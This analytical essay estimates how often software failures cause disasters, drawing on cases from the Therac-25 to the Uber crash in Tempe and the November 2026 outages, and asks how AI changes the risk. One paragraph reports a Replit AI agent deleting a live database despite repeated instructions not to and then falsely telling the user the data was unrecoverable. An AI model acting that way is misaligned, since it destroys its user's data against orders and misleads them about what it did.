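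High-reliability theory gives less reason for optimism about new technology than its name suggests. If good safety records depend on stable, well-understood equipment, even careful organisations should expect more trouble in the early years, then improvement as they learn. An analyst using STAMP looks for changes in who or what controls a process, what information the controller receives, and which old constraints are still enforced. STAMP is the most useful of the three approaches for finding a missing defence, but its list of constraints doesn't show how often accidents will happen.

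Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, draw on earlier work that reconciles Perrow with high-reliability theory by considering how organisations change over time. A careful organisation may operate safely for years while its staff gradually depart from written procedures to save effort, which is called *practical drift*. When an emergency then requires close coordination, they may no longer be capable of it. Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI to make such accidents more common because it makes systems harder for operators to understand.

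Drift fits the FirstEnergy case well, since the company had become used to alarm failures and had let trees grow into its power lines. Drift cannot explain Ariane 5, which failed less than a minute into its first flight. A new control system therefore has at least two dangerous periods. One comes when people first use it in untested conditions, and another comes years later, when a good record has led them to neglect its defences.

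## Estimating how often and how large from a wider set of failures

The Therac-25, Ariane 5, the 2003 blackout and the 737 MAX became famous because they were deadly, costly or instructive, so counting them does not tell us how often such accidents happen. The count of four in the 41 years from 1985 to 2025, or about one a decade, mostly reflects what engineers choose to write about. Two of the four were too small to count as serious. Three airliner crashes of the 1990s in which software played some part each killed more people than the second 737 MAX crash, but few people remember them as software accidents.

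Famous cases also tend to have simple technical explanations. A counter that returns to zero is easy to describe in a textbook, whereas a pilot's misunderstanding of an autopilot looks like human error and gets left off lists of software failures. Eric Wong and colleagues reviewed a larger set of 14 accidents, but a review of known accidents still leaves out the ones nobody noticed. To estimate a rate, we need lists compiled by a stated rule.

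### Deaths up to 1992

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, tried to count every computer-related accidental death worldwide up to the end of 1992. His main source was a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann published readers' reports of computer failures. MacKenzie read every issue and looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation into each death. He counted a death if the computer was an important cause, even if it worked as designed and a person misused or misunderstood it. He usually included cases where the information was poor.

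| Main cause | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 988, plus "tens" | 92% |
| Physical causes, mostly radio interference | 48 | 4% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% |
| Too little information | 9 | 1% |

MacKenzie estimated the total at 1,100 ± 1,000 deaths, a range based on judgement rather than statistical calculation. Correcting for missed cases could roughly double the 1,100, and a very strict definition could reduce it to about 100. Even a total of 2,000 would be less than half the 4,274 deaths on British roads in 1992 alone.

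The 3 per cent for software error is easy to misread because it leaves out most requirements errors, which were counted in the largest category. It comes from two cases of coding error, the Therac-25, with two deaths, and a Patriot missile battery, with 28. One crash counted in the largest category was that of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had told the aircraft to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. The control unit showed both settings as two-digit numbers. A display that makes a steep descent look like a gentle one is a design fault, and moving this crash to the software category would raise that category's total from 30 deaths to 117.

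Three accidents account for 816 of the deaths, or 76 per cent. An airliner on a sightseeing flight crashed in Antarctica in 1979, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, and the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Without them, the count would have been about 260, plus the "tens". Because the total depends so heavily on three accidents, it is a poor guide to a typical year.

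The count also covers small accidents poorly. It includes only 22 deaths involving computer-controlled industrial machinery other than robots, because such accidents usually kill one person on an employer's premises and get little press coverage. MacKenzie thought this was the most important gap. The count of 11 robot deaths is probably closer to complete, because the media found robot accidents newsworthy. In one British data set on computer-controlled industrial equipment, there were 14 major injuries and 40 minor ones for every death.

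### NASA's catalogue of 55 incidents

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies a second set of failures, 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, some deadly and some not. Two NASA teams spent two years looking for every well-documented case in which software behaved unexpectedly and different code might have changed the outcome. Nine in ten of the incidents are from aerospace, and the rest are well-known examples from medicine and commerce, including the Therac-25 and the 2003 blackout.

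Seven of the 55 incidents involved deaths, 19 destroyed a vehicle or mission, and 12 were close calls. The software produced wrong output in 47 cases and stopped or lagged badly in the other eight. A crashed program is fairly easy to detect with a timer that checks for a regular signal, but that timer would not detect a program that keeps running and gives wrong commands. Restarting the computer would have helped in only four cases.

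Prokop judged that missing code caused 22 of the incidents, often because nobody had foreseen the situation, and that only ten were traditional programming errors. This agrees with Leveson's view that flawed requirements cause more accidents than coding errors do, although Prokop made these judgements in hindsight and calls them subjective.

These shares are also unstable. Prokop's *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), an earlier version, lists 47 incidents, of which 30 per cent, or about 14, involved missing code. When the list grew by eight, the share rose to 40 per cent, or about 22 of 55. All eight new incidents would have had to involve missing code to produce that rise on their own, so Prokop probably reclassified some older ones too.

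The deaths are even more concentrated than in MacKenzie's count. The seven fatal entries total 403 deaths, 346 of them from the 737 MAX. The average over all 55 incidents is 7.3 deaths, or 1.1 without the 737 MAX. If a NASA analyst had calculated the average in early 2018, the result would have been too low by a factor of nearly seven within about a year.

We can't calculate a failure rate per hour of use from either list, because neither records how much software ran without trouble. The lists are more useful for finding accidents beyond the four famous cases.

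### Failures that lasted from minutes to years

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery that should have intercepted it never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the battery's clock, which counted in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer used a value that was very slightly too small, and the error grew for as long as the system ran. After eight hours, the area in which the radar looked for its target had shifted by 20 per cent. At 50 per cent it would lose the target, so the limit was

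8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours.

The Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army had received Israeli data showing the drift two weeks before the attack, and it released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so an order to restart every few hours would have kept the drift small. Even so, a working Patriot might still have missed the Scud.

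In Panama, the fault lay in the software that planned radiotherapy, not in the machine that delivered it. IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) explains that the program allowed for four metal blocks to shield healthy tissue, and a doctor wanted five. Staff found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one. The program then drew the correct diagram but, for at least one way of entering the blocks, calculated a treatment time about twice as long as it should have been. Nobody checked the result by hand. The hospital treated 28 patients this way from August 2000 to March 2001. Eight had died by the time international experts arrived in May, at least five of them probably from radiation, and the experts expected serious complications in about three quarters of the survivors.

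The opposite mistake, giving too little radiation, lasted much longer. From 1982 to 1991, the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in England underdosed about 1,000 cancer patients because staff kept making a correction by hand that the hospital's new software already made. According to MacKenzie, clinicians judged that the error had probably caused tens of deaths. The hospital discovered it only when it installed a new planning system. Underdoses are harder to notice than overdoses because cancer can return even after correct treatment, whereas a radiation burn gives staff a reason to examine the machine.

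Three recent cases involved software changes or updates. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, according to Microsoft, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers had already crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand. Parametrix, a company that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

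In September 2025 a firewall upgrade at the Australian telephone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls for more than half a day. Authorities linked at least two deaths to the outage. Ordinary calls still worked, so the network appeared to be working normally, and staff did not pass on customers' first complaints. As in the 2003 blackout, the failure lasted because the people who could have ended it did not know about it.

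The Airbus recall went much better. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost height on its way from Mexico to New Jersey, and about 15 people needed hospital treatment. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On 28 November it told airlines to repair some 6,000 aircraft before their next regular flight. For most, this meant going back to an earlier version of the software, and airlines finished nearly all the repairs within days.

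### Harm per event and number of events

Two accidents with the same death toll can come about in very different ways. One way to separate them is to write

total harm = harm per event × number of events before withdrawal.

This split is a way to compare these cases, not an established method. The first factor depends mainly on what the machine can affect, such as one patient, one aircraft or a region's power supply. The second depends on how many copies are in use, how often something triggers the fault, and how long people take to recognise it.

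| Case | Harm per event | Events before withdrawal | Time to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | One patient overdosed; three of six died of it | 6 | 617 days |
| Ariane 5 | No deaths; about $770 million destroyed | 1 | None; no others in service |
| 2003 blackout | About 90 deaths in New York; $4 billion to $10 billion | 1 | At least eight weeks |
| 737 MAX | 173 deaths on average | 2 | 135 days |
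| Airbus A320 | No deaths; about 15 people injured | 1 | 29 days |

The Therac-25 caused several deaths only because it stayed in use after its first accident, whereas the 737 MAX's first crash was a disaster by itself. Boeing and the FAA could still have limited the number of crashes after that one, but only a different design could have reduced the harm from a single failure.

The A320 recall came about four and a half times sooner than the 737 MAX grounding, partly because Airbus could return to an older version of the software, while Boeing had to redesign MCAS. We can't say how many deaths the recall prevented, if any, because nobody knows how often solar radiation would have caused the same fault or whether the next crew would have recovered.

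In radiotherapy, the second factor can vary by more than a hundredfold. The Therac-25's faults occurred only with unusual timing and caused six known overdoses in 20 months. The Panama error affected all 28 patients treated with the modified method within about seven months. The North Staffordshire error, whose harm was hardest to see, affected about 1,000 patients. How quickly a system is withdrawn therefore matters most when each injury is small or appears to have a natural cause.

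CrowdStrike's update shows why a quick withdrawal doesn't always help. If thousands of machines receive the same fault and something triggers it in all of them at once, the failures happen before anyone can react. The NASA catalogue has a small military example from 2007, when F-22 fighters on their first deployment lost navigation and communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Any condition that many machines meet at the same time, such as a date, an update or a signal from a shared server, can turn many small accidents into one large one.

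A serious disaster, as defined earlier, is a single accident, so the first factor mostly determines whether a failure reaches the threshold. A forecaster should look for such a disaster in equipment that holds or serves many people, or in many machines that can fail together. A radiotherapy machine may injure patients for years without causing one.

### Accidents with at least 100 deaths

The lists contain six accidents since 1985 in which at least 100 people died and software played some part. *Baseline*, a technology magazine, included two of them in a list of deaths linked to software. It reports that a jury held the maker of an airliner's flight-management system 17 per cent responsible for a crash near Cali, Colombia, and that a software problem had weakened a radar that could have prevented the crash of a Korean airliner in 1997. *London Ambulance Disaster*, a page on software failures,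 attributes the crash of a China Airlines jet at Nagoya, Japan, to confusion between the co-pilot and the autopilot.

| Accident | Deaths | What software contributed | Definitions that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | The ship's main display did not show height changes in real time | Broad |
| Nagoya, 1994 | 264 | The co-pilot and autopilot worked against each other | Broad |
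| Cali, 1995 | 159 | The flight-management system shared the blame | Middle, broad |
| Korean airliner, 1997 | 225 | A warning radar was not fully working | Middle, broad |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 189 and 157 | MCAS pushed the nose down | All |

The *narrow* definition counts accidents in which the software's behaviour was a main cause. The *middle* definition adds accidents in which a jury verdict or other published account named a software defect or the software's maker as a lesser cause. The *broad* definition also includes accidents in which the software seems to have worked as designed but people misunderstood it.

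The Iranian airliner is the most doubtful entry because the crew of the *Vincennes* fired on purpose. They believed it was a military aircraft diving towards the ship, although the ship's combat system had correctly tracked it as climbing. MacKenzie treats the misidentification as an accident and notes that the crew of a less computerised American ship nearby identified the aircraft correctly. Someone who excludes all military action would drop this case.

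The two 737 MAX crashes involved the same design fault, and the second happened only because airlines kept flying the model after the first. We therefore count them as one event when estimating the chance of at least one serious accident, which depends on how often a new fault causes its first disaster. We count both crashes when estimating the expected number of accidents.

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, and *k* of them happened in 41 years, the chance of at least one in the next five years is

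P = 1 − e^(−5*k*/41).

With one event, the exponent is −0.12 and the chance is about 11 per cent. With five, the exponent is −0.61 and the chance is about 46 per cent.

| Definition | Events, 737 MAX counted once | Chance in five years | Chance if it counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 11% | 22% |
| Middle | 3 | 31% | 39% |
| Broad | 5 | 46% | 52% |

Small changes to the threshold would also change the count. The Strasbourg crash fell 13 deaths short of it. The 2003 blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in New York alone and may well have passed 100 across the region, which would make it a sixth event under the broad definition.

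The middle definition is probably the fairest, because most inquiries find too many causes besides software for an accident to meet the narrow one, while the broad one includes cases in which a better-trained crew might have had no trouble with the same software.

### Accidents costing at least $1 billion

Losses should also be adjusted for inflation, since otherwise rising prices alone would make billion-dollar accidents more common over the 41 years of the count. The Ariane 5 explosion caused a loss of about $770 million in 1996, which was below the billion-dollar threshold. American consumer prices rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 1996 and 2021, so the same loss is about $1.3 billion in 2021 dollars, which the Metaculus questions use.

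The NASA catalogue also includes an accident that is rarely listed with the famous four. In 2008 a B-2 bomber crashed on take-off in Guam after its flight computers, using bad sensor data, pitched the nose up. The US Air Force valued the lost aircraft at about $1.4 billion. Software also acted on false readings in the 737 MAX crashes, but the B-2 carried only two people, who both ejected safely, so its crash adds to the financial losses and not to the deaths.

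Two events, Ariane 5 and the B-2, meet the narrow definition. The middle definition adds the 2003 blackout, and the broad one also adds CrowdStrike and the 737 MAX. CrowdStrike's product is not control software, but it crashed computers that airlines and hospitals relied on. For the 737 MAX, nearly all of Boeing's $18 billion estimate came from the grounding rather than direct damage. The counts of two, three and five give chances of 22, 31 and 46 per cent, respectively, of at least one such event over five years.

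An accident is serious if it passes either threshold, so the two lists need combining, with the 737 MAX counted only once.

| Definition | At least 100 deaths | At least $1 billion | Either | Chance of either in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 2 | 3 | 31% |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 6 | 52% |
| Broad | 5 | 5 | 9 | 67% |

Adding expensive accidents therefore doubles the middle count, and a forecaster who considers only mass casualties will miss about half of the qualifying events.

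### How the estimate could be wrong

With so few cases, chance would leave a wide range of estimates even if everyone agreed on the definitions. The 95 per cent interval for the five-year chance of an accident with at least 100 deaths is 0.3 to 49 per cent under the narrow definition, 7 to 66 per cent under the middle one and 18 to 76 per cent under the broad one. Finding one overlooked crash, or removing one from the count, would change the narrow result more than any improvement in the formula.

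None of the accidents since 1985 in these lists killed 1,000 people. The rule used earlier for the blackout's alarm software gives an upper limit of 3/41 such accidents a year, or about a 31 per cent chance of at least one over five years, so 41 years without one do not show that such an accident is very unlikely. Over six years, the limit for deaths from all software is about 36 per cent, which suggests that the 40 per cent chance Metaculus users gave to an AI malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032 was too high. The average loss is even harder to estimate than the frequency, since the next accident could cause more damage than all the earlier ones combined.

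A constant yearly rate assumes that the world's exposure to dangerous software stays the same, but airlines, hospitals and power companies use far more of it than in 1985. If use doubles every ten years and the risk per unit of use does not change, the expected number of accidents in the next five years is about 3.6 times as high as under a constant rate, because most of the past 41 years involved much less software. Three past events would then imply a 73 per cent chance of at least one accident in the next five years, instead of 31 per cent.

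If better safety practice halved the risk per unit of use every ten years, it would cancel out the growth in use, and the constant rate would be right. The deadliest accidents give some support to this. Four of the five in the broad list happened between 1988 and 1997 and the fifth in 2018, although computers had spread a great deal in between. But incidents in the NASA catalogue became more frequent, with 36 in the 30 years from 1990 to 2019 and nine in the next four years. Better records and more space launches could explain the increase, so the evidence does not settle which trend is stronger.

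Safety practice can also get worse. MacKenzie was puzzled that such error-prone technology had killed so few people. He thought the most likely reason was that engineers believed computers were dangerous, and so kept them out of the most critical roles or added interlocks and backups. The low death toll then encourages people to trust computers more and remove those protections, as AECL did with the Therac-25. A base rate taken from a period when engineers were cautious will therefore be too low once they trust computers more.

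**Under-reporting.** Computer failures become public only when they are of general interest, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011). Deaths spread over many places are therefore easier to miss than airliner crashes, which always attract reporters and investigators. For example, *Baseline* lists three deaths from the 2003 blackout, while the later estimate for New York is 90. Investigators can also miss software's role in an accident, because a software error leaves no physical trace, whereas a broken component often survives a crash. They may have to reproduce the exact conditions to find the error. MacKenzie's sources were also mostly in English, so accidents in the Soviet bloc and the developing world are probably missing.

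Death counts differ even for well-known accidents. MacKenzie attributes two deaths to the Therac-25, including the last overdose makes it three, and Prokop gives four. Figures for Panama range from five to 15, partly because patients continued to die after the first reports. Neither disagreement affects whether an accident reaches a threshold of 100, but both are reasons to distrust precise totals.

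Most of these problems could make our estimate too high or too low, but under-reporting can only make it too low. A reasonable central estimate for the chance of a serious accident involving software of any kind is about 50 per cent over five years, though anything from 20 to 80 per cent would fit the record.

### From all software to AI

Every event behind these figures involved conventional software. The estimate therefore answers a broader question than the one about AI, and would be correct for AI-linked disasters only if AI wrote, changed or ran all the control software in use. To narrow it down, a forecaster can multiply the expected number of accidents by two further quantities:

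expected AI-linked accidents = 0.73 × *a* × *r*.

Here 0.73 is the middle definition's expected number of serious accidents in five years (6 × 5/41), *a* is AI's share of control software in dangerous use, and *r* is how risky AI-linked software is compared with conventional software. Suppose AI's share is 20 per cent. If AI-linked software is as risky as conventional software, the expected number of serious AI-linked accidents is 0.15 and the chance of at least one is about 14 per cent. If it is three times as risky, the chance is about 36 per cent, and if it is half as risky, about 7 per cent.

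The share that matters is AI's share of the software running in aircraft, hospitals, power grids and factories, weighted by how much harm that software could do. AI's share of newly written code is much easier to measure but can be far higher, because an airliner or a power station may use the same control programs for decades. However, a single AI-written update could immediately make an old system count towards the share of running software.

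## What changes when AI writes the code or runs the controls

Nobody has measured how risky AI-linked control software is compared with conventional software. But we can judge whether AI raises or lowers the risk by looking at the factors that determined how much harm earlier failures did.

| Factor | AI runs the controls | AI writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Shared faults | Worse: a whole fleet runs one model | Worse: different models tend to make the same mistakes |
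| Independent interlocks | No change, unless the maker removes them | No change |
| Human rescue | Worse when a person only watches | Somewhat worse: fewer people understand the code |
| Testing against a specification | Worse: no complete specification exists | Better where a computer can check a proof |
| Time to withdrawal | Often better, because makers can update machines remotely | Mixed: repairs are quick to write but can cause new failures |

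### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
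| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified the object as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified it as unknown and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle again, found no room to steer around it, and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |
| 0 | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the label changed, the program stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg had been crossing steadily for several seconds, but the program repeatedly treated her as if she had just appeared. It also could not classify her correctly, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

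Uber's engineers had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake hard. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would slow gently and rely on the operator.

The car had enough time to stop. When the system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at 20 metres a second. At Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed

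20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres.

Even at 1.2 seconds, with about 22 metres left and a speed of 19 metres a second, full braking would have cut the speed at impact to

√(19² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7 metres a second,

or about 16 mph. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the true figure would have been higher, but still well below 39 mph.

The Volvo that Uber adapted came with its own automatic emergency brakes. Uber disabled them whenever its computer was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. This removed an independent interlock, as AECL had done with the Therac-25. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, its brakes prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

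The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and seldom checked whether they were watching the road. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also warned that people tend to stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that nearly always works.

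The unstable labels came from the software that recognises what the sensors detect, which is the part of driving that engineers hand to AI. The other problems came from conventional engineering decisions to discard the object's history, delay the brakes, disconnect the Volvo's safety system and leave one bored employee as the last defence. A forecaster who knew only about the Therac-25 and 737 MAX failures would have recognised most of this accident.

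### Later accidents with AI in control

In China on 29 March 2025, a driver also took over but could not prevent a crash, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway and killed three students. According to the company's data, the car was driving itself at 116 km/h under the driver's supervision when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier between one and three seconds after that, at about 97 km/h. The driver therefore had at most about four seconds between the warning and the impact, the same time FAA guidance allowed pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser.

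Removing the driver avoids this problem but creates others. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, as its rules required, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the rule needed an exception for a person under the car. Leaving it out was a requirements error, as in the case of the acid tank's stuck float.

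There is also good evidence that AI can make driving safer. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury. The researchers have an obvious interest in the result, and the comparison depends on how they estimated the human crash rate, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

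That average is a poor guide to failures that many cars share. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights. The cars could treat such lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came slowly. Human drivers would not all have depended on one remote team. A fleet can therefore have a low rate of ordinary crashes and still carry a higher risk than human drivers do of the rare, very large ones that would count as a serious disaster.

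The evidence from surgery is weaker. In February 2026, Reuters reported on TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In the three years or so before its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other problems, and at least ten patients were injured. Two reportedly had strokes after surgeons damaged a major artery. The reports are unconfirmed and do not show that AI was responsible, and they may have increased partly because more hospitals were using the device. Its current owner said there was no credible evidence of a link between the AI and the injuries. If the system did show an instrument in the wrong place, the harm came through a loss of accurate information, because the surgeon still controlled the instrument.

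Industrial accidents are even harder to classify. In November 2023 a robot at a South Korean vegetable-packing plant crushed a worker, apparently because it failed to distinguish him from a box. It is unclear from press accounts whether the robot used a trained model or an ordinary sensor. The same is probably true of many small industrial accidents of the kind MacKenzie's count missed.

Remote updates can reach a whole fleet overnight, which should let companies withdraw a faulty system sooner, but they still have to recognise the fault, admit it and correct it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the San Francisco accident, far sooner than regulators acted on the Therac-25 or the 737 MAX. Yet Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a report that left out the dragging. Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 cars for a remote software update in September 2025,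 174 days after the fatal crash. After Waymo updated its taxis to stop them driving past stopped school buses, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations.

### Code that an AI wrote

Engineers can read and test a conventional program that an AI wrote, as they can any other. But using AI to write it changes how mistakes arise and how many people understand the code.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs shared more mistakes than chance would predict, and AI models seem to have the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guesses among three wrong options would agree about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had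 especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

This evidence is indirect because it comes from questions rather than control programs, but it weakens the case for having one AI write a program and another write the backup or review it. Human programmers share misconceptions too, but no single programmer writes code for a large share of the world's companies. If a popular coding model regularly leaves out a check for a frozen sensor, the same flaw could appear in many unrelated factories, and investigators might treat each accident as a local mistake.

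Companies may also have fewer people who can find a fault under pressure. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, against 67 per cent for those without, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The participants were mostly junior and the experiment was short, so it is weak evidence about experienced engineers who use AI for years. But after an accident, a company needs people who can find errors. In Tyler, the hospital physicist and the operator reproduced the Therac-25's malfunction because they could reconstruct exactly what had happened.

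In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor, although he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Lemkin's instruction protected the data only if the agent followed it, whereas the separation is an interlock outside the agent and works whatever the agent does. Engineers can still add barriers like this when they use AI, just as AECL could have kept its hardware interlocks.

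### Proof as a counterweight

AI can also remove faults that ordinary tests miss. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before the proofs would work. A proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input within given limits, including inputs that nobody has tested. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

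Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. If AI greatly reduces that work, engineers could apply them to the kinds of error that went unnoticed for years in older control systems.

The four historical cases suggest how much this would help. If an engineer at AECL had tried to prove that the Therac-25 never starts treatment without checking its turntable, the attempt would have failed on the 256th pass, when the counter returned to zero, and exposed the bug. Similarly, trying to prove that only one process at a time could write to FirstEnergy's alarm data would have exposed the race condition there.

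Whether a proof would have exposed the Ariane 5 error depends on the flight speeds in the specification. An attempt to prove that the horizontal bias fits in 16 bits would have succeeded with Ariane 4's speeds and failed with Ariane 5's, which the specification left out. A proof that MCAS followed its detailed rules would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

Proofs therefore work best against coding errors, but most serious accidents seem to involve requirements errors. Many of the properties engineers prove also have little direct connection to physical harm. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. That is valuable, but a program with no memory errors can still leave an acid valve open. Writing a formal specification might still help indirectly, because somebody has to state what the program may assume about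 its sensors.

Certification protects in a different way, by slowing adoption. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends against using AI to correct faults in every safety class except the lowest. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires developers of the most critical programs to trace their code to written requirements. An engineer can do that for an AI-written program, given enough time, but not for the millions of trained numbers inside a model. These rules mainly reduce the share of safety-critical software that involves AI, not the risk from the AI-linked software that remains. They also don't protect people from products released under weaker rules, as driver-assistance systems have been.

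### A week of outages

Several large computer systems failed within a few days in November 2026, and many people suspected AI. The failures suggest a third, indirect route to harm, in which AI changes how quickly people alter their software but doesn't write the faulty program or run the machine.

On 12 November Microsoft's email and office services began to fail around the world. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) puts the disruption at just under 24 hours. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) attributes the defect to a July update. The update had passed its load tests, but engineers had run those tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores.

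The problem involved locks, which let only one process at a time use shared data. FirstEnergy's alarm program failed because two processes could write at once. On Microsoft's servers, too many processes queued and used up the machine's capacity, and the queues were worse on newer machines with more cores. This surfaced only when some servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams chat program had moved onto the remaining ones, and North America reached its busiest hours.

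Constantin reports that nearly 14 per cent of capacity was missing. That alone raised the load on each remaining server by

1 / 0.86 − 1 ≈ 16 per cent.

When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next one, much as current had moved between power lines in Ohio. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive, so if total traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have faced at least five times its normal load. Microsoft could not quickly return to an older version because the faulty code was months old, so its engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

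Microsoft said the outage had nothing to do with "cyber or AI / agents", and nothing in its explanation contradicts this. But the denial is about the cause of the outage and leaves open whether a coding assistant helped write the July update.

### The chlorine accident

The outage contributed to physical injuries in Germany. On 13 November an automatic dosing system put far too much chlorine into the pool of the Hotel Ling Bao, part of the Phantasialand theme park near Cologne. The pool's safety system detected the problem and emailed a warning, but it did not reach the staff. Nobody knew anything was wrong until guests had trouble breathing, according to *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault into a hospital trip* (Sharma, 2026). Fifteen people were hurt, most with irritated airways, and four went to hospital. About 40 emergency workers attended.

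This was a loss of information, like the silent alarms before the 2003 blackout. The chlorine sensor worked, and a person who received its warning could have cleared the pool. But the designers made a safety alarm depend on an office email service that thousands of other organisations also used. A local siren would have worked during the outage. Better still, the sensor could have cut the power to the dosing pump without waiting for someone to read a message.

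Nobody has shown that AI caused either the dosing fault or the email failure, so this was not an AI-linked accident. It does show how a problem in ordinary office software can affect people through equipment that the software's maker doesn't know about and so can't test for. Here the maker was Microsoft, and the equipment was at a swimming pool in Brühl.

### What stopped the flights

On the same day, the FAA halted departures across the United States from about 3:30 pm until 8:15 pm Eastern time. According to the agency's account, reproduced in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a flood of data disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked traffic from two sites, in Texas and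 Arkansas.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November and ran into trouble again because of a flaw in a fibre-optic line, but went ahead. The router then sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network.

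L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The company also said that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Both explanations could be true, since a bad installation could have exposed the incompatibility. The main difference is that Bedford puts more of the blame on the technicians, while L3Harris puts more on the equipment. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators on 2 December that a configuration error and poor monitoring had both contributed. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* notes that he was describing investigators' findings so far.

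People first suspected SMART, a new AI system at the FAA. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency ruled it out the same evening. The FAA later explained that SMART does not feed the air traffic control system. The router explanation is well supported, because blocking the two sites ended the flood and investigators later recreated what had happened in El Dorado. Neither Bedford nor L3Harris attributed the failure to AI or to a security patch.

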